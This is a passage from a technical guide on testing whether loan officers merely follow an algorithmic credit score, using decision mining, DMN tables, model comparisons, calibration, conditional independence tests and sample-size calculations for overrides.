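A rule can also be accurate without describing how anyone decides. In *Comparing decision mining approaches with regard to the meaningfulness of their results*, Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma (2021) tested an ordinary decision tree against two methods that can compare one column with another. BranchMiner, an existing tool, adds columns that combine pairs of variables. Their extended tree adds a true-or-false column for each comparison between two numerical columns, such as "offered amount is at least the requested amount". They trained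 each method on 90% of the cases and measured accuracy on the rest.

| Data | Method | Accuracy | True conditions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 simulated workpieces | Ordinary tree | 100% | 0 of 6 |
| | BranchMiner | 98.7% | 1 of 6 |
| | Extended tree | 100% | 6 of 6 |
| BPI Challenge 2017 loan log | Ordinary tree | 72% | 0 of 1 |
| | BranchMiner | 70% | 0 of 1 |
| | Extended tree | 73% | 1 of 1 |
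| 2020 travel-expense log | Ordinary tree | 100% | 0 of 1 |
| | BranchMiner | 84.5% | 0 of 1 |
| | Extended tree | 83% | 1 of 1 |

The true rule is known only for the simulated data. For the real logs, Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma assumed one plausible condition each.

In the simulation, a workpiece passes if each of three measurements lies between its own lower and upper limits. The ordinary tree compared the measurements with fixed constants, for example requiring one to lie between 29.5 and 70.5. Its score of zero out of six is harsh, because the constants almost matched the limits in the data, but its rule would fail if somebody changed those limits.

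A lender runs the same risk when it moves its threshold. Suppose the threshold rises from 600 to 620 halfway through the log, and officers follow every recommendation. Applicants who score from 600 to 619 get loans before the change but not after it. A decision tree that has only the score and the case facts may use income or debt to separate the approved applicants from the rejected ones, so officers who merely follow the score appear to weigh the facts. Including the recommendation as displayed, or a column comparing the score with the threshold in force at the time, prevents this.

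The rules from the loan log were mostly meaningless. The ordinary tree's printed rule had 16 conditions, eight of them about the number of repayment terms. BranchMiner's entire rule was that an offer is accepted if the credit score does not equal the monthly cost. Only one of the extended tree's seven conditions made sense to Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma.

The accuracy figures are also unimpressive given the base rate. The log's "Accepted" field, which is true for 70% of offers, is very probably what the three methods predicted. A credit score almost never equals a monthly cost, so BranchMiner's rule amounts to "always accepted", and its accuracy is exactly the base rate. The ordinary tree and the extended tree beat a constant guess by only two and three percentage points, respectively.

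*Applying Process Mining for Loan Approvals in a Banking Institution* (Carvallo, Henning and colleagues, 2017) counts applications instead of offers and reports that 54.8% ended in approval, 33.2% in cancellation and 12% in denial. The 72% accuracy concerns a different outcome, so comparing it with 54.8% would make it look misleadingly good. A test of the bank's own decisions would leave out the cancellations, most of which happened because customers did not reply. The bank approved 17,228 of the remaining 20,980 applications, so the base rate is 82%.

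The "Accepted" field may be a running recommendation and not an outcome, but the challenge's official description (*13th International Workshop on Business Process Intelligence 2017*, 2017) defines it as whether the customer accepted the offer. Under either definition, the mined rules are not evidence about how loan officers use a score.

In the travel log, the ordinary tree predicted overspending perfectly using the rule that the overspent amount exceeds 10.11. That column restates the outcome, which is a form of leakage. The extended tree's rule, that the requested budget is less than the total declared, had the lowest accuracy of the three but made the most sense. Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma recommend treating mined rules as candidates until someone who knows the process has checked them, and accepting that a log may contain no meaningful rule.

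### Write the rule in DMN

Decision Model and Notation, or *DMN*, is a standard for writing decision rules that both staff and software can use. The first of its two layers is a *decision requirements diagram*, which shows what information each decision needs. *Towards a Holistic Discovery of Decisions in Process-Aware Information Systems* (De Smedt, Hasić and colleagues, 2017) defines the diagram as containing decisions, input data and arrows. An arrow leads to each decision from every piece of data or earlier decision it requires, and the arrows can't form a loop.

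The second layer contains the logic of each decision, often as a decision table. A DMN decision table has one row per rule, unlike the table of past cases used for mining. The score-only rule from the loan example needs two rows.

| Rule | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 or above | approve |
| 2 | below 600 | refuse |

If the log records income verification, the mined table might also use case facts. A dash means the column does not matter for that rule.

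| Rule | Score | Recent arrears | Income verified | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 or above | no | – | approve |
| 2 | 600 or above | yes | yes | approve |
| 3 | 600 or above | yes | no | refuse |
| 4 | below 600 | – | – | refuse |

The second table is right for 985 of the 1,000 decisions and the first for 955. The gain is only three percentage points, but it changes the answer to whether officers use anything besides the score.

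A table's *hit policy* determines what happens if a case matches more than one rule. Both tables above use the *unique* policy, under which no case may match two rules. Under the *first* policy, the first matching row applies. The second table could then begin with "600 or above, arrears, income not verified: refuse", followed by "600 or above: approve" and "anything else: refuse". This version is shorter, but its second row would be misleading if quoted alone, because officers refuse the high-scoring cases that match the first row. Other policies rank the outcomes by priority or collect all of them.

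The unique policy doesn't allow overlapping rules, so it suits the rules from a tree, whose paths never overlap. If the log shows that similar applicants were sometimes approved and sometimes refused, choosing "first" or "priority" would give each case a single answer that the data don't support. It's better to report the share of approvals beside the rule.

The requirements diagram shows what merely following the score looks like. In the score-only model, income and debts lead to the score, the score leads to the recommendation, and only the recommendation leads to the approval. In the other model, arrows also run directly from arrears and income verification to the approval. But a mined arrow means only that the information helps predict the decision, so Officers A and B from the first section would get the same diagram.

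### Mining whole decision models

An organisation that wants to mine the whole diagram instead of a single table can use the method in Bazhenova's doctoral thesis, *Discovery of Decision Models Complementary to Process Models* (2018). The method first learns a rule for each branch point, then checks the columns for further decisions. For each column, it builds a tree from values recorded earlier or at the same time. If the tree predicts every value in the column, or enough to meet a threshold set by the user, the column counts as a separate decision. If not, and the column is numerical, the method tries simple formulas such as duration = amount / monthly rate.

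To connect the decisions, the method checks whether the outcome of an earlier decision can replace the facts behind it. In Bazhenova's simulated loan process, one tree predicts an applicant's risk level from the amount, premium status and duration. Another predicts it from the duration and an earlier choice between a full check, a standard check and no check. Both trees predict the risk level perfectly, so the method draws an arrow from the choice of check to the risk level.

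A model's score can replace case facts in the same way, so the arrow does not show whether the approver used the score or the facts. An arrow's direction can be just as uncertain. If duration equals amount divided by rate, then amount equals duration times rate, and the method finds both relationships. Bazhenova has an expert choose which one to keep.

In the same simulation, the mined rule for approval depends on risk alone. The bank approves applications with a risk level of 2 or below and rejects the rest, which is exactly the rule built into the simulation. On a real log of this process, the finding would be weaker because the expert records the risk level in the same activity as the decision. The risk level could be a reason for the decision or a way of writing it up afterwards.

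De Smedt and colleagues object that mining one branch point at a time misses information that affects a much later decision. Their method instead counts how often each activity changes a variable, then builds a model to predict the new value from the other variables. If the model predicts well enough, the activity counts as a decision; otherwise it counts as supplying data. The method then connects the decisions through the variables they share.

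Their paper treats good prediction as a sign of a causal link, but prediction cannot establish one. They acknowledge a related weakness in that variables set at the same time predict each other. The method also does not count an activity as a decision if it only sends a case down one path without changing a variable. Anyone testing approvers therefore needs a log that stores the officer's "approve" or "refuse" as a value. Otherwise, the officer may not appear in the diagram at all.

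Leewis, Smit and Versendaal (2024), in *Discovering operational decisions from data*, modified C4.5 to create DM45, which reads a log of decisions, leaves the tree unpruned, produces a DMN model and simplifies the resulting tables. An unpruned tree is more likely to keep rare overrides, but its leaves still predict the majority outcome. In the loan example without income verification, even an unpruned tree would predict approval for applicants with arrears, unless further splits happened to isolate the refusals. Such splits may be accidental, so the rule needs checking on decisions that the algorithm has not seen.

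Terms for the quality of mined DMN models need careful reading because their meanings can differ. *Precision, Fitness, Generalization, and Simplicity as Quality Dimensions for Decision Discovery Algorithms* (2025) defines fitness as the average of two proportions, the proportion of the log's column names that also appear in the model and the proportion of its values that do. Precision is the proportion of the model's names and values that appear in the log. In the paper's environmental permit example, fitness is 86.7% and precision is 79.5%.

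These measures compare vocabulary and do not check whether the rules give the right outcomes. A table with every outcome reversed could still score 100% on both. The measures also penalise a rule for using only the score. If a log contains income, debt, arrears, score and outcome, such a rule uses two of the five columns (score and outcome), so that part of its fitness is 40% even if it predicts every decision correctly. To test approvers, the analyst should use Mannhardt and colleagues' measures or count the errors directly.

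### Tools

Several free tools can do this. ProM includes Rozinat and van der Aalst's Decision Miner and the overlapping-rules method. In Python, eXdpn extracts a table of past decisions for each branch point. *CPN-Py* (Berti and van der Aalst, 2025) uses PM4Py to discover a process model from a log and can add mined rules to its branches.

Commercial software can be quicker to use but makes choices that affect the result. According to IBM's product documentation, *Decision rules mining*, IBM Process Mining uses only data attached to the event immediately before the branch. If the system calculates the score at 9:03 and the officer opens the file at 10:15, the score must also appear in the "Open file" event, or the software cannot find a rule that uses it. Where possible, the software also picks the simplest setting that gives every path at least one rule. This makes rare paths less likely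 to disappear, but IBM warns that the rules can become overly complicated.

For each rule, IBM reports *coverage*, the share of cases on a path that met the rule's condition, and *precision*, the share of cases meeting the condition that took the path. These figures are often more informative than overall accuracy. In the loan example, the rule "refuse below 600" has a precision of 291/300, or 97%, but a coverage of only 291/327, or 89%. The other 36 refusals, about one in nine, went to applicants whose scores were high enough for approval, and those files are the ones to read first.

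## Measure how well the score alone predicts the outcome

A mined rule that uses only the score may predict almost every decision correctly and still leave out something officers rely on. To measure how much the score explains, the analyst fits several models to the decision table, each with different columns, and compares their predictions.

The example here is an invented lender whose officers made 2,000 loan decisions.

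| Recommendation | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 1,372 | 28 | 1,400 |
| Refuse | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| Total | 1,402 | 598 | 2,000 |

Officers agreed with the recommendation 1,942 times, or 97.1%. They approved 1,402 loans, so the base rate is 70.1%.

### Five models, tested on held-out decisions

Before fitting anything, the analyst sets some decisions aside. A model with more columns nearly always fits its own training data better, so the analyst can tell whether the extra columns help only by testing on these *held-out* decisions. If officers decided an application twice, both rows should go in the same set, either training or held-out.

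The analyst then fits five models, each of which gives every loan a probability of approval:

- The *base-rate* model gives every loan the same probability, the share of loans approved in the training data.
- The *recommendation-only* model uses "approve" or "refuse" as the officer saw it.
- The *score-only* model uses the number.
- The *case-facts-only* model uses income, debts, arrears and anything else logged before the decision, but not the score or recommendation.
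- The *everything* model uses all of these columns.

The differences between the models are more informative than any single result.

| Comparison | What a clear improvement means |
|---|---|
| Recommendation-only against base-rate | Outcomes vary with the recommendation |
| Score-only against recommendation-only | Applicants with the same recommendation fare differently depending on their score, for example 605 or 780 |
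| Everything against score-only | Some recorded fact predicts the outcome beyond the score |
| Everything against case-facts-only | The score predicts the outcome beyond the recorded facts |

The third comparison matters most, because it bears directly on whether officers merely follow the score. A small gap there is ambiguous. Arrears may add nothing to the score because officers ignore them, or because the score already gives them the weight that officers would. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) similarly notes that a new signal that adds little value to someone's decisions is either irrelevant or already reflected in them.

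The fourth comparison is easy to misread. If the lender calculates the score from income, debts and arrears alone, a good case-facts model can reconstruct it, so the score adds nothing to the prediction even if officers look only at the score. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the same redundancy for an expert, who gains little from an AI that mainly summarises an X-ray the expert already uses. But a score built from thousands of variables that the analyst doesn't have may predict well because it carries information about some of them.

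Even the model that uses everything in the log will usually leave some outcomes unexplained, because officers may be inconsistent or may know things that nobody logged. Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma suggest that the rules mined from the 2017 loan log may have performed badly because the outcome depended on facts outside the log, such as an offer from another bank.

All the models should use the same flexible algorithm. Suppose officers approve at a score of 600 and refuse at 599. A logistic regression fits a smooth S-shaped curve, so its score-only version will blur that jump and predict poorly near the threshold. If the analyst compares it with an everything model built from hundreds of decision trees, part of the improvement will come from the algorithm rather than the case facts.

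### Five ways to measure the predictions

In the example, the 2,000 loans are the held-out decisions, and the training data happen to have the same proportions. Overrides are no more common near the threshold than far from it, so the score doesn't improve predictions once the recommendation is known. Income, debts and arrears don't either, but on their own they predict officers' decisions fairly well. The case-facts model predicts approval for 1,400 loans, of which officers approved 1,301, and refusal for 600, of which officers refused 499.

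| Model | Accuracy | Kappa | Area under the curve | Log loss (bits) | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 70.1% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.880 | 0% |
| Case-facts-only | 90.0% | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.454 | 48% |
| Recommendation-only | 97.1% | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.185 | 79% |
| Score-only | 97.1% | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.185 | 79% |
| Everything | 97.1% | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.185 | 79% |

*Accuracy* is the share of outcomes that the model predicts correctly. For the recommendation-only model, it equals the agreement rate. High accuracy can be misleading because the base-rate model already gets 70.1%.

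*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The software recommends approval for 70% of loans and officers approve 70.1%. If their decisions were unrelated, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.701 + 0.3 × 0.299 = 58.0% of loans. They actually agree on 97.1%, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond that expected level, is (0.971 − 0.580) / (1 − 0.580) = 0.93. A high kappa shows that the decisions are related, but it does not rule out that officers and software reached the same view separately.

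The *area under the curve*, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen approved loan has a higher predicted probability of approval than a randomly chosen refused one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a model that ranks loans no better than chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't measure whether the probabilities are accurate. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged.

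*Log loss* does use the probabilities. If *q*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the outcome that actually occurred in case *i*, and there are *n* cases, then

log loss = −(1/*n*) Σ log₂ *q*ᵢ

When the software recommends approval, officers approve 98% of the time. For these loans, the recommendation-only model therefore assigns a probability of 98% to approval and 2% to refusal, so its log loss is 0.03 bits for each approval and 5.6 bits for each refusal. Its average log loss over all 2,000 loans is 0.185 bits.

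The *share of uncertainty explained* compares this with the base-rate model:

share explained = 1 − (log loss of the model) / (log loss of the base-rate model)

For the recommendation, this is 1 − 0.185/0.880 = 79%. Statisticians call it McFadden's R-squared. It is the most useful of the five measures for comparing models on the same decisions, but it has no everyday interpretation, and 79% does not mean that officers followed the recommendation in 79% of cases.

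### Check that the probabilities are right

Log loss compares models fairly only if they are *calibrated*, meaning that officers approve about 80% of the loans to which the model gives an 80% probability of approval. A model can rank cases well without being calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues tested a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It ranked tumours well, with an AUC of 0.91, but 23% more of them were malignant than it predicted. Researchers often don't report calibration. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which 63% of models came with a measure of ranking and only 36% with one of calibration.

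Suppose the recommendation-only model gave the 1,400 loans recommended for approval a 99.9% probability of approval instead of 98%. Its accuracy and AUC would not change, but the share explained would fall from 79% to 74%, because each of the 28 refusals would add about 10 bits to the total log loss. Models with many columns are prone to this overconfidence. An everything model can therefore contain a useful fact and still have a worse log loss than the score-only model, and comparing the two would then hide the officers' second reason.

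To check whether the predicted probabilities match actual approval rates, the analyst sorts the held-out loans into groups by predicted probability and compares each group's average prediction with the share approved. If the two differ, the analyst can adjust the probabilities using a separate portion of the data. Accuracy doesn't reliably show whether the adjustment worked. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the tumour model, log loss improved but accuracy at the recommended 10% threshold got worse.

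### A second reason that hardly changes the numbers

So far, adding the recorded facts to the recommendation hasn't improved the prediction. Now suppose the analyst finds in the paper files that a colleague had handwritten a warning about possible fraud on 100 of the 1,400 loans recommended for approval before the officer decided. The officers confirm that they investigate these warnings and refuse the loan if they can't resolve them.

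| Loans recommended for approval | Approved | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a fraud note | 76 | 24 | 24% |
| Without a fraud note | 1,296 | 4 | 0.3% |

The note accounts for 24 of the 28 refusals. Yet adding it to the everything model barely affects the main figures.

| Measure | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| Kappa | 0.93 | 0.93 |
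| Area under the curve | 0.966 | 0.984 |
| Log loss (bits) | 0.185 | 0.145 |
| Uncertainty explained | 79% | 83% |

Officers approved most of the loans that had a note, so accuracy and kappa stay the same, and a pruned decision tree still gives the rule "approve at 600 or above, otherwise refuse". The share explained rises by only about four percentage points because the note appears on 5% of the loans and the recommendation already separates most approvals from most refusals.

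The note looks more important when measured against the uncertainty that the recommendation leaves. It removes about a fifth of that uncertainty across all loans, and 40% among loans recommended for approval. It also accounts for 24 of the lender's 58 overrides. Whenever the recommendation predicts well, these figures belong next to the overall share, because any second reason can add only a little to that share.

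The officers also investigated the 76 loans they later approved. All 76 count as agreement with the recommendation, so the agreement rate includes some of the officers' most careful work. An analyst using only the electronic log would not have seen that work.

### Test whether any case fact still matters

Comparing refusal rates with and without the note, among loans with the same recommendation, is a simple *conditional independence test*. Its null hypothesis is that the outcome *Y* is independent of the case facts *X* once the score or recommendation *S* is known:

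*Y* ⊥ *X* | *S*

If this is true, then among loans with the same *S*, knowing the facts does not help to predict the outcome. To test the fraud note, the analyst can shuffle the data:

1. Group the loans by recommendation.
2. Count the refusals among loans with a note, which is 24.
3. Reassign the notes at random within each group and count again. On average, only two of the 100 loans with a note will now be refusals, because officers refused 2% of the whole group.
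4. Repeat this 1,000 times and see how often the count reaches 24.

The score will almost certainly predict the outcome less well in every one of the 1,000 shuffled arrangements than in the real data. The *p*-value is then 1/1,001, or about 0.001, because the real data counts as one of the 1,001 arrangements, and the analyst rejects the null hypothesis.

When an analyst tests many facts, some will seem to matter by luck. If 20 unrelated facts are all irrelevant and the analyst tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The analyst should use a stricter level for each fact or test them all together, by shuffling whole sets of facts and measuring how much the everything model's log loss worsens.

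#### Holding a score constant is harder

The shuffle is easy because the recommendation has only two values. If officers also see the score, the analyst has to hold the score constant too, but few loans will have exactly the same score. Grouping scores into bands can create a false result. In this invented example, officers look only at the score, refusing 10% of applicants who score 600–649 and 2% of those who score 650–699, whether or not the applicant has arrears.

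| Score | With arrears | Refused | Without arrears | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600–649 | 300 | 30 (10%) | 700 | 70 (10%) |
| 650–699 | 100 | 2 (2%) | 900 | 18 (2%) |
| 600–699 combined | 400 | 32 (8%) | 1,600 | 88 (5.5%) |

In the combined band, applicants with arrears seem to fare worse, but only because they tend to have lower scores. An analyst who used this band would wrongly conclude that officers consider arrears.

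There is no general solution. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that if *S* is continuous, a test that keeps false alarms below 5% for every possible distribution has at most a 5% chance of detecting any real dependence. The theorem does not apply when *S* takes only a few values, as a recommendation does. Credit scores are whole numbers, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them either, but with one or two loans at each score, testing is about as hard in practice.

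*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example in which two quantities both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of *S*. They are unrelated once *S* is known exactly, but they look strongly related to anyone who doesn't know to check that decimal place. In practice, the paper finds, false alarms come mainly from errors in estimating how the other variables depend on *S*. Using the wide score band is a cruder form of the same error.

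Shah and Peters therefore propose a test in which the analyst predicts both the outcome and the case fact from the score, then calculates the error of each prediction for every loan. If the fact still matters once the score is taken into account, the two errors will tend to be correlated. For the fraud note, with the recommendation in place of the score, the products of the errors add up to 22, which is the 24 refusals observed minus the 2 expected. The false-alarm rate is reliable in large samples if both predictions are reasonably accurate, so the analyst can use whichever method predicts best.

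This test can miss effects that cancel out. If self-employed applicants fare worse than others at low scores and better at high scores, the average difference may be close to zero. The same can happen when one officer is strict with the self-employed and another is lenient. Testing officers and score ranges separately helps, but leaves fewer cases for each test. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) similarly warns that these tests become less able to detect real dependence as the analyst holds more variables constant.

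#### What each result allows the analyst to say

Rejecting the null hypothesis means that some recorded fact predicts the outcome even among cases with the same score. If the table holds the score that officers saw, and the analyst has modelled its effect correctly, this is evidence against the claim that they merely follow it. The fact may still be a proxy for something else, such as a house rule or the habits of the officer who handles those cases. The result also doesn't show how many decisions involved judgement. In the example, officers may have copied the recommendation for 1,296 of the 1,300 loans that had no note.

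Statistical significance alone doesn't show that a fact matters much. With a million loans, a difference in refusal rates of a fraction of a percentage point could be statistically significant. The analyst should report the refusal rates as well as the *p*-value.

If the test does not reject the null hypothesis, the analyst can say only that these data show no effect of these facts beyond the score. Officers may merely follow the score, but there may also be too few overrides to detect an effect. Officers may also weigh the same evidence as the model in the same way, or use evidence that the log doesn't contain. At this lender, for example, the analyst would have found no effect without the column for fraud notes.

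### Look for unrecorded evidence in later results

If officers use good evidence that nobody logged, their decisions should help predict what happens to the borrower afterwards. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test for this and applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. They compared doctors' decisions to admit or discharge with a standard risk score based on nine patient characteristics.

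Judged on accuracy alone, the doctors did poorly. They admitted 86% of patients, and 55% of their decisions matched what patients turned out to need. A rule that admitted everyone with a risk score above 7 was right 79% of the time.

Alur and colleagues then paired patients who were identical on all nine characteristics and randomly swapped the two doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors used nothing beyond those characteristics, a swap should be as likely to improve accuracy as to reduce it. A swap could change accuracy only when the two patients had received different decisions and had different outcomes, which was true of 44 of the 1,000 pairs. In 42 of those 44, the swap reduced accuracy. The doctors had therefore used something that the nine characteristics did not capture, even though a simple rule was more accurate overall.

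For a lender, the test is whether approval predicts repayment among applicants with the same score and recorded facts. An officer who merely follows the score adds no further information about repayment. But refused applicants get no loan, so the lender normally can't see whether they would have repaid one. The hospital study largely avoided this problem because the researchers could see whether discharged patients came back. Alur and colleagues also caution that their test doesn't account for decisions that change the outcome, as when a high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default.

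*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers who work with an algorithm, to check whether their actions predict students' later results better than the administrative data alone. The test doesn't require saved risk scores if the analyst has the data behind them. This could help with older logs that contain the applicant's details but not the score the officer saw.

### Why no agreement rate marks a decision as automatic

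The same agreement rate can result from very different behaviour, so a fixed cutoff, such as approvers agreeing with the model more than 95% of the time, can't reliably show that decisions are automatic. For example, a second lender also has 2,000 loans, but its software recommends approval much more often.

| Second lender's recommendation | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 1,911 | 29 |
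| Refuse | 29 | 31 |

Agreement is again 97.1%. However, 97% of applicants get a loan, so guessing approval every time does almost as well. Kappa is 0.50 instead of 0.93, and the recommendation explains 29% of the uncertainty instead of 79%. When the software recommends refusal, these officers overrule it almost half the time.

Agreement also depends on which cases reach the officer. If the first lender received another 8,000 applications so clear that nobody could reasonably disagree with the software, agreement would rise from 97.1% to 99.4%, even though officers handled the original 2,000 exactly as before.

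The agreement rate also doesn't show how often officers changed their minds. Suppose both lenders had asked officers to record their own view before seeing the recommendation. At one lender, this first view differed from the recommendation in 200 cases, and officers switched to the recommendation in 142 of them. At the other, it differed in 60 cases, and officers switched in two. Both lenders would have 58 overrides and 97.1% agreement, but officers who initially disagreed switched 71% of the time at one and 3% at the other. For this reason, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures acceptance of AI advice only among cases where the person's first decision differed from it.

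The right amount of agreement also depends on how accurate the model is. An override rate of 3% may be too high if the model is wrong 1% of the time, and far too low if it is wrong 20% of the time. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a normal acceptance rate, and that they usually define excessive reliance by whether the advice was correct.

Using kappa or the share explained instead of agreement would not give a usable cut-off either. The first lender's kappa is 0.93 whether or not officers investigate fraud warnings. The choice of measure also changes how strong the score looks. The case facts explain 61% as much as the recommendation does, but their AUC exceeds 0.5 by 82% as much.

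A fixed limit on agreement would also be easy to evade. If the limit were 95%, a lender could tell officers to reverse one recommendation in 20 at random. Agreement would fall to 95% without anyone reading a file, and officers would deny some applicants loans for no reason.

Agreement rates are more useful for deciding what to investigate. If one officer's rate rises from 90% to 99% while the cases and the model stay the same, somebody should find out why, even if 99% is normal elsewhere in the organisation.

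## Check whether there are enough cases and enough overrides

Even a log of 2,000 decisions can contain few overrides. At the lender with 97.1% agreement, officers departed from the recommendation only 58 times, and those 58 overrides provide nearly all the information about whether anything besides the recommendation affects their decisions.

### Why the overrides set the limit

A case fact, such as arrears, can show an effect only where cases with the same recommendation received different final decisions. If officers had approved all 1,400 loans that the software recommended for approval, applicants with and without arrears would have received the same decision, and no analysis could detect an effect of arrears.

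For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, the total variation across *n* cases is *np*(1 − *p*). If the analyst ignores the recommendation, the lender's log contains 2,000 × 0.701 × 0.299 = 419 units of variation. Within the two groups of loans that share a recommendation, only 1,400 × 0.02 × 0.98 + 600 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 56 units remain, which is close to the number of overrides, 58. Adding 8,000 easy cases in which every officer agreed with the software would still leave the variation within groups below 58.

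Medical statisticians have studied this problem because many of the diseases they predict are rare. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, explain that the effective sample size for a yes-or-no outcome is roughly the size of the smaller outcome group. For a model of approvals and refusals, that would be the lender's 598 refusals. That figure is far too high for this test, because the software had recommended 570 of those refusals.

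The overrides also run in two directions, with 28 refusals against advice to approve and 30 approvals against advice to refuse. Arrears should make the refusals more common and the approvals less common, so the two effects can cancel out if the analyst pools the overrides. Examining each direction separately is safer, but it leaves about 30 overrides for each analysis.

### How many facts 58 overrides can support

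An old rule of thumb requires at least ten events for each predictor, where an event is a case with the rarer outcome, here an override. With 58 overrides, the analyst could consider five predictors. Riley and colleagues point out that the rule actually applies to *parameters*, the separate numbers a model has to estimate. Employment status with four categories takes three parameters, and a curved effect of income takes at least two, so these two predictors would use up the limit of five. Predictors that the analyst tries and then drops also count, because each one is another chance to fit a chance pattern in the data.

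The evidence for requiring ten events per predictor is weak. Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, compared three well-known simulation studies. One supported the rule, another found severe problems mainly at two to four events per predictor, and a third found substantial problems even above ten. Van Smeden and colleagues then simulated 10,000 datasets in each of 465 scenarios and found that the conclusions depended heavily on how researchers treated *separation*, which occurs when some combination of predictors divides the two outcomes perfectly.

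Separation could easily occur in a log of overrides. For example, if officers refused every applicant whose income they could not verify, ordinary logistic regression would have no finite estimate for the effect of unverified income, and the software might print a warning or an extremely large number. Deleting the income-verification column would remove the clearest sign that officers use something besides the score. Firth's correction, a small adjustment, keeps the estimate finite, and in the simulations it also removed most of the small-sample bias.

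Riley and colleagues replace the rule of ten with four calculations and take the largest sample size that results. The sample must be large enough to:

1. estimate the overall rate of the outcome precisely;
2. keep the average error in the predicted probabilities small;
3. limit *shrinkage*, the amount by which an analyst would have to pull the predictions towards the average to make them right for new cases;
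4. keep the model's apparent fit close to its real fit.

Their usual targets for the first two steps are errors of at most five percentage points, which is too loose when the override rate itself is 2.9%. The third step is often the most demanding. For *P* candidate parameters, it requires

*n* = *P* / [(*S* − 1) ln(1 − *R*²/*S*)]

cases, where *S* is 0.9 if the analyst wants at most 10% shrinkage. *R*² is the Cox–Snell measure of how much better the model fits than a constant guess. Its maximum is well below 1 for rare outcomes, and for a 2.9% override rate it is 0.23. The analyst has to guess in advance how much of that maximum the case facts will reach.

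| Share of the maximum fit reached | Decisions needed per parameter | Parameters that 2,000 decisions support |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 775 | 2 |
| 10% | 385 | 5 |
| 15% | 255 | 7 |

The old rule's figure of five parameters is therefore about right if the facts predict overrides modestly well, but too high if they predict them poorly. Riley and colleagues used 15% as a cautious assumption in an example about pre-eclampsia. Under that assumption, the 1,400 loans recommended for approval, with their 28 refusals, would be enough for only four parameters.

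The formula underestimates the number of cases needed when the predictors are very strong. In *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated models with ten predictors. When the outcome occurred in 10% of cases and the area under the curve was 0.75, the formula gave 1,143 cases, but 1,267 were needed. At an area of 0.90, it gave 366, but 693 were needed. A model that predicts approval from the recommendation has an area of 0.97 at this lender, so the analyst should not rely on the formula for that model.

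Riley and colleagues cite evidence that flexible machine-learning methods may need over ten times as many events per predictor as logistic regression, and can remain unstable with more than 200 events per predictor. The everything model from the previous section could therefore miss a real second reason because 58 overrides are too few to train it. With so few overrides, it also makes sense to use cross-validation instead of setting half the decisions aside permanently. The analyst holds out a different tenth of the data each time and combines the results, so all the decisions stay in use.

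Simulation is the most adaptable way to check a planned analysis. Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, generate thousands of models at a given sample size and measure how much worse they perform than a reference model. The analyst can then look for a sample size that gives adequate performance on average, or one that gives a high probability of adequate performance. Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, recommend considering the probability, because a sample size that works on average can still produce many poor models. This matters because an organisation normally has just one log, and good average performance across simulated logs doesn't guarantee a good model from that one.

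### How precisely the log shows the override rate

Suppose an officer has no overrides in 300 cases. If the officer's true override rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no overrides in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Since −ln 0.05 is about 3, the limit is about 3/*n*, known as the *rule of three*. For 300 cases, the limit is about 1%. At that rate, a lender making 50,000 decisions a year would have 500 overrides.

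*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* applies the rule to an imagined hospital that has moved 100 low-risk heart patients to beds without monitors and seen no cardiac arrests. The true risk could still be as high as 3%. Likewise, an officer with no overrides in 100 cases could have a true override rate of up to 3%, just above the lender's average of 2.9%. Even if all 20 officers at a lender had a true rate of 2.9%, we would expect about one of them to have no overrides in 100 cases.

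When the log does contain overrides, the number of cases needed to estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, is

*n* = (1.96/*d*)² *p*(1 − *p*)

To estimate a 2% rate to within half a percentage point, the analyst needs (1.96/0.005)² × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 3,000 cases. Halving the margin to a quarter of a point would take about 12,000. The lender's 58 overrides in 2,000 decisions give an interval from 2.2% to 3.6%, again assuming independent cases. The formula also applies to the share of planted errors that approvers catch.

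### Showing that an effect is small

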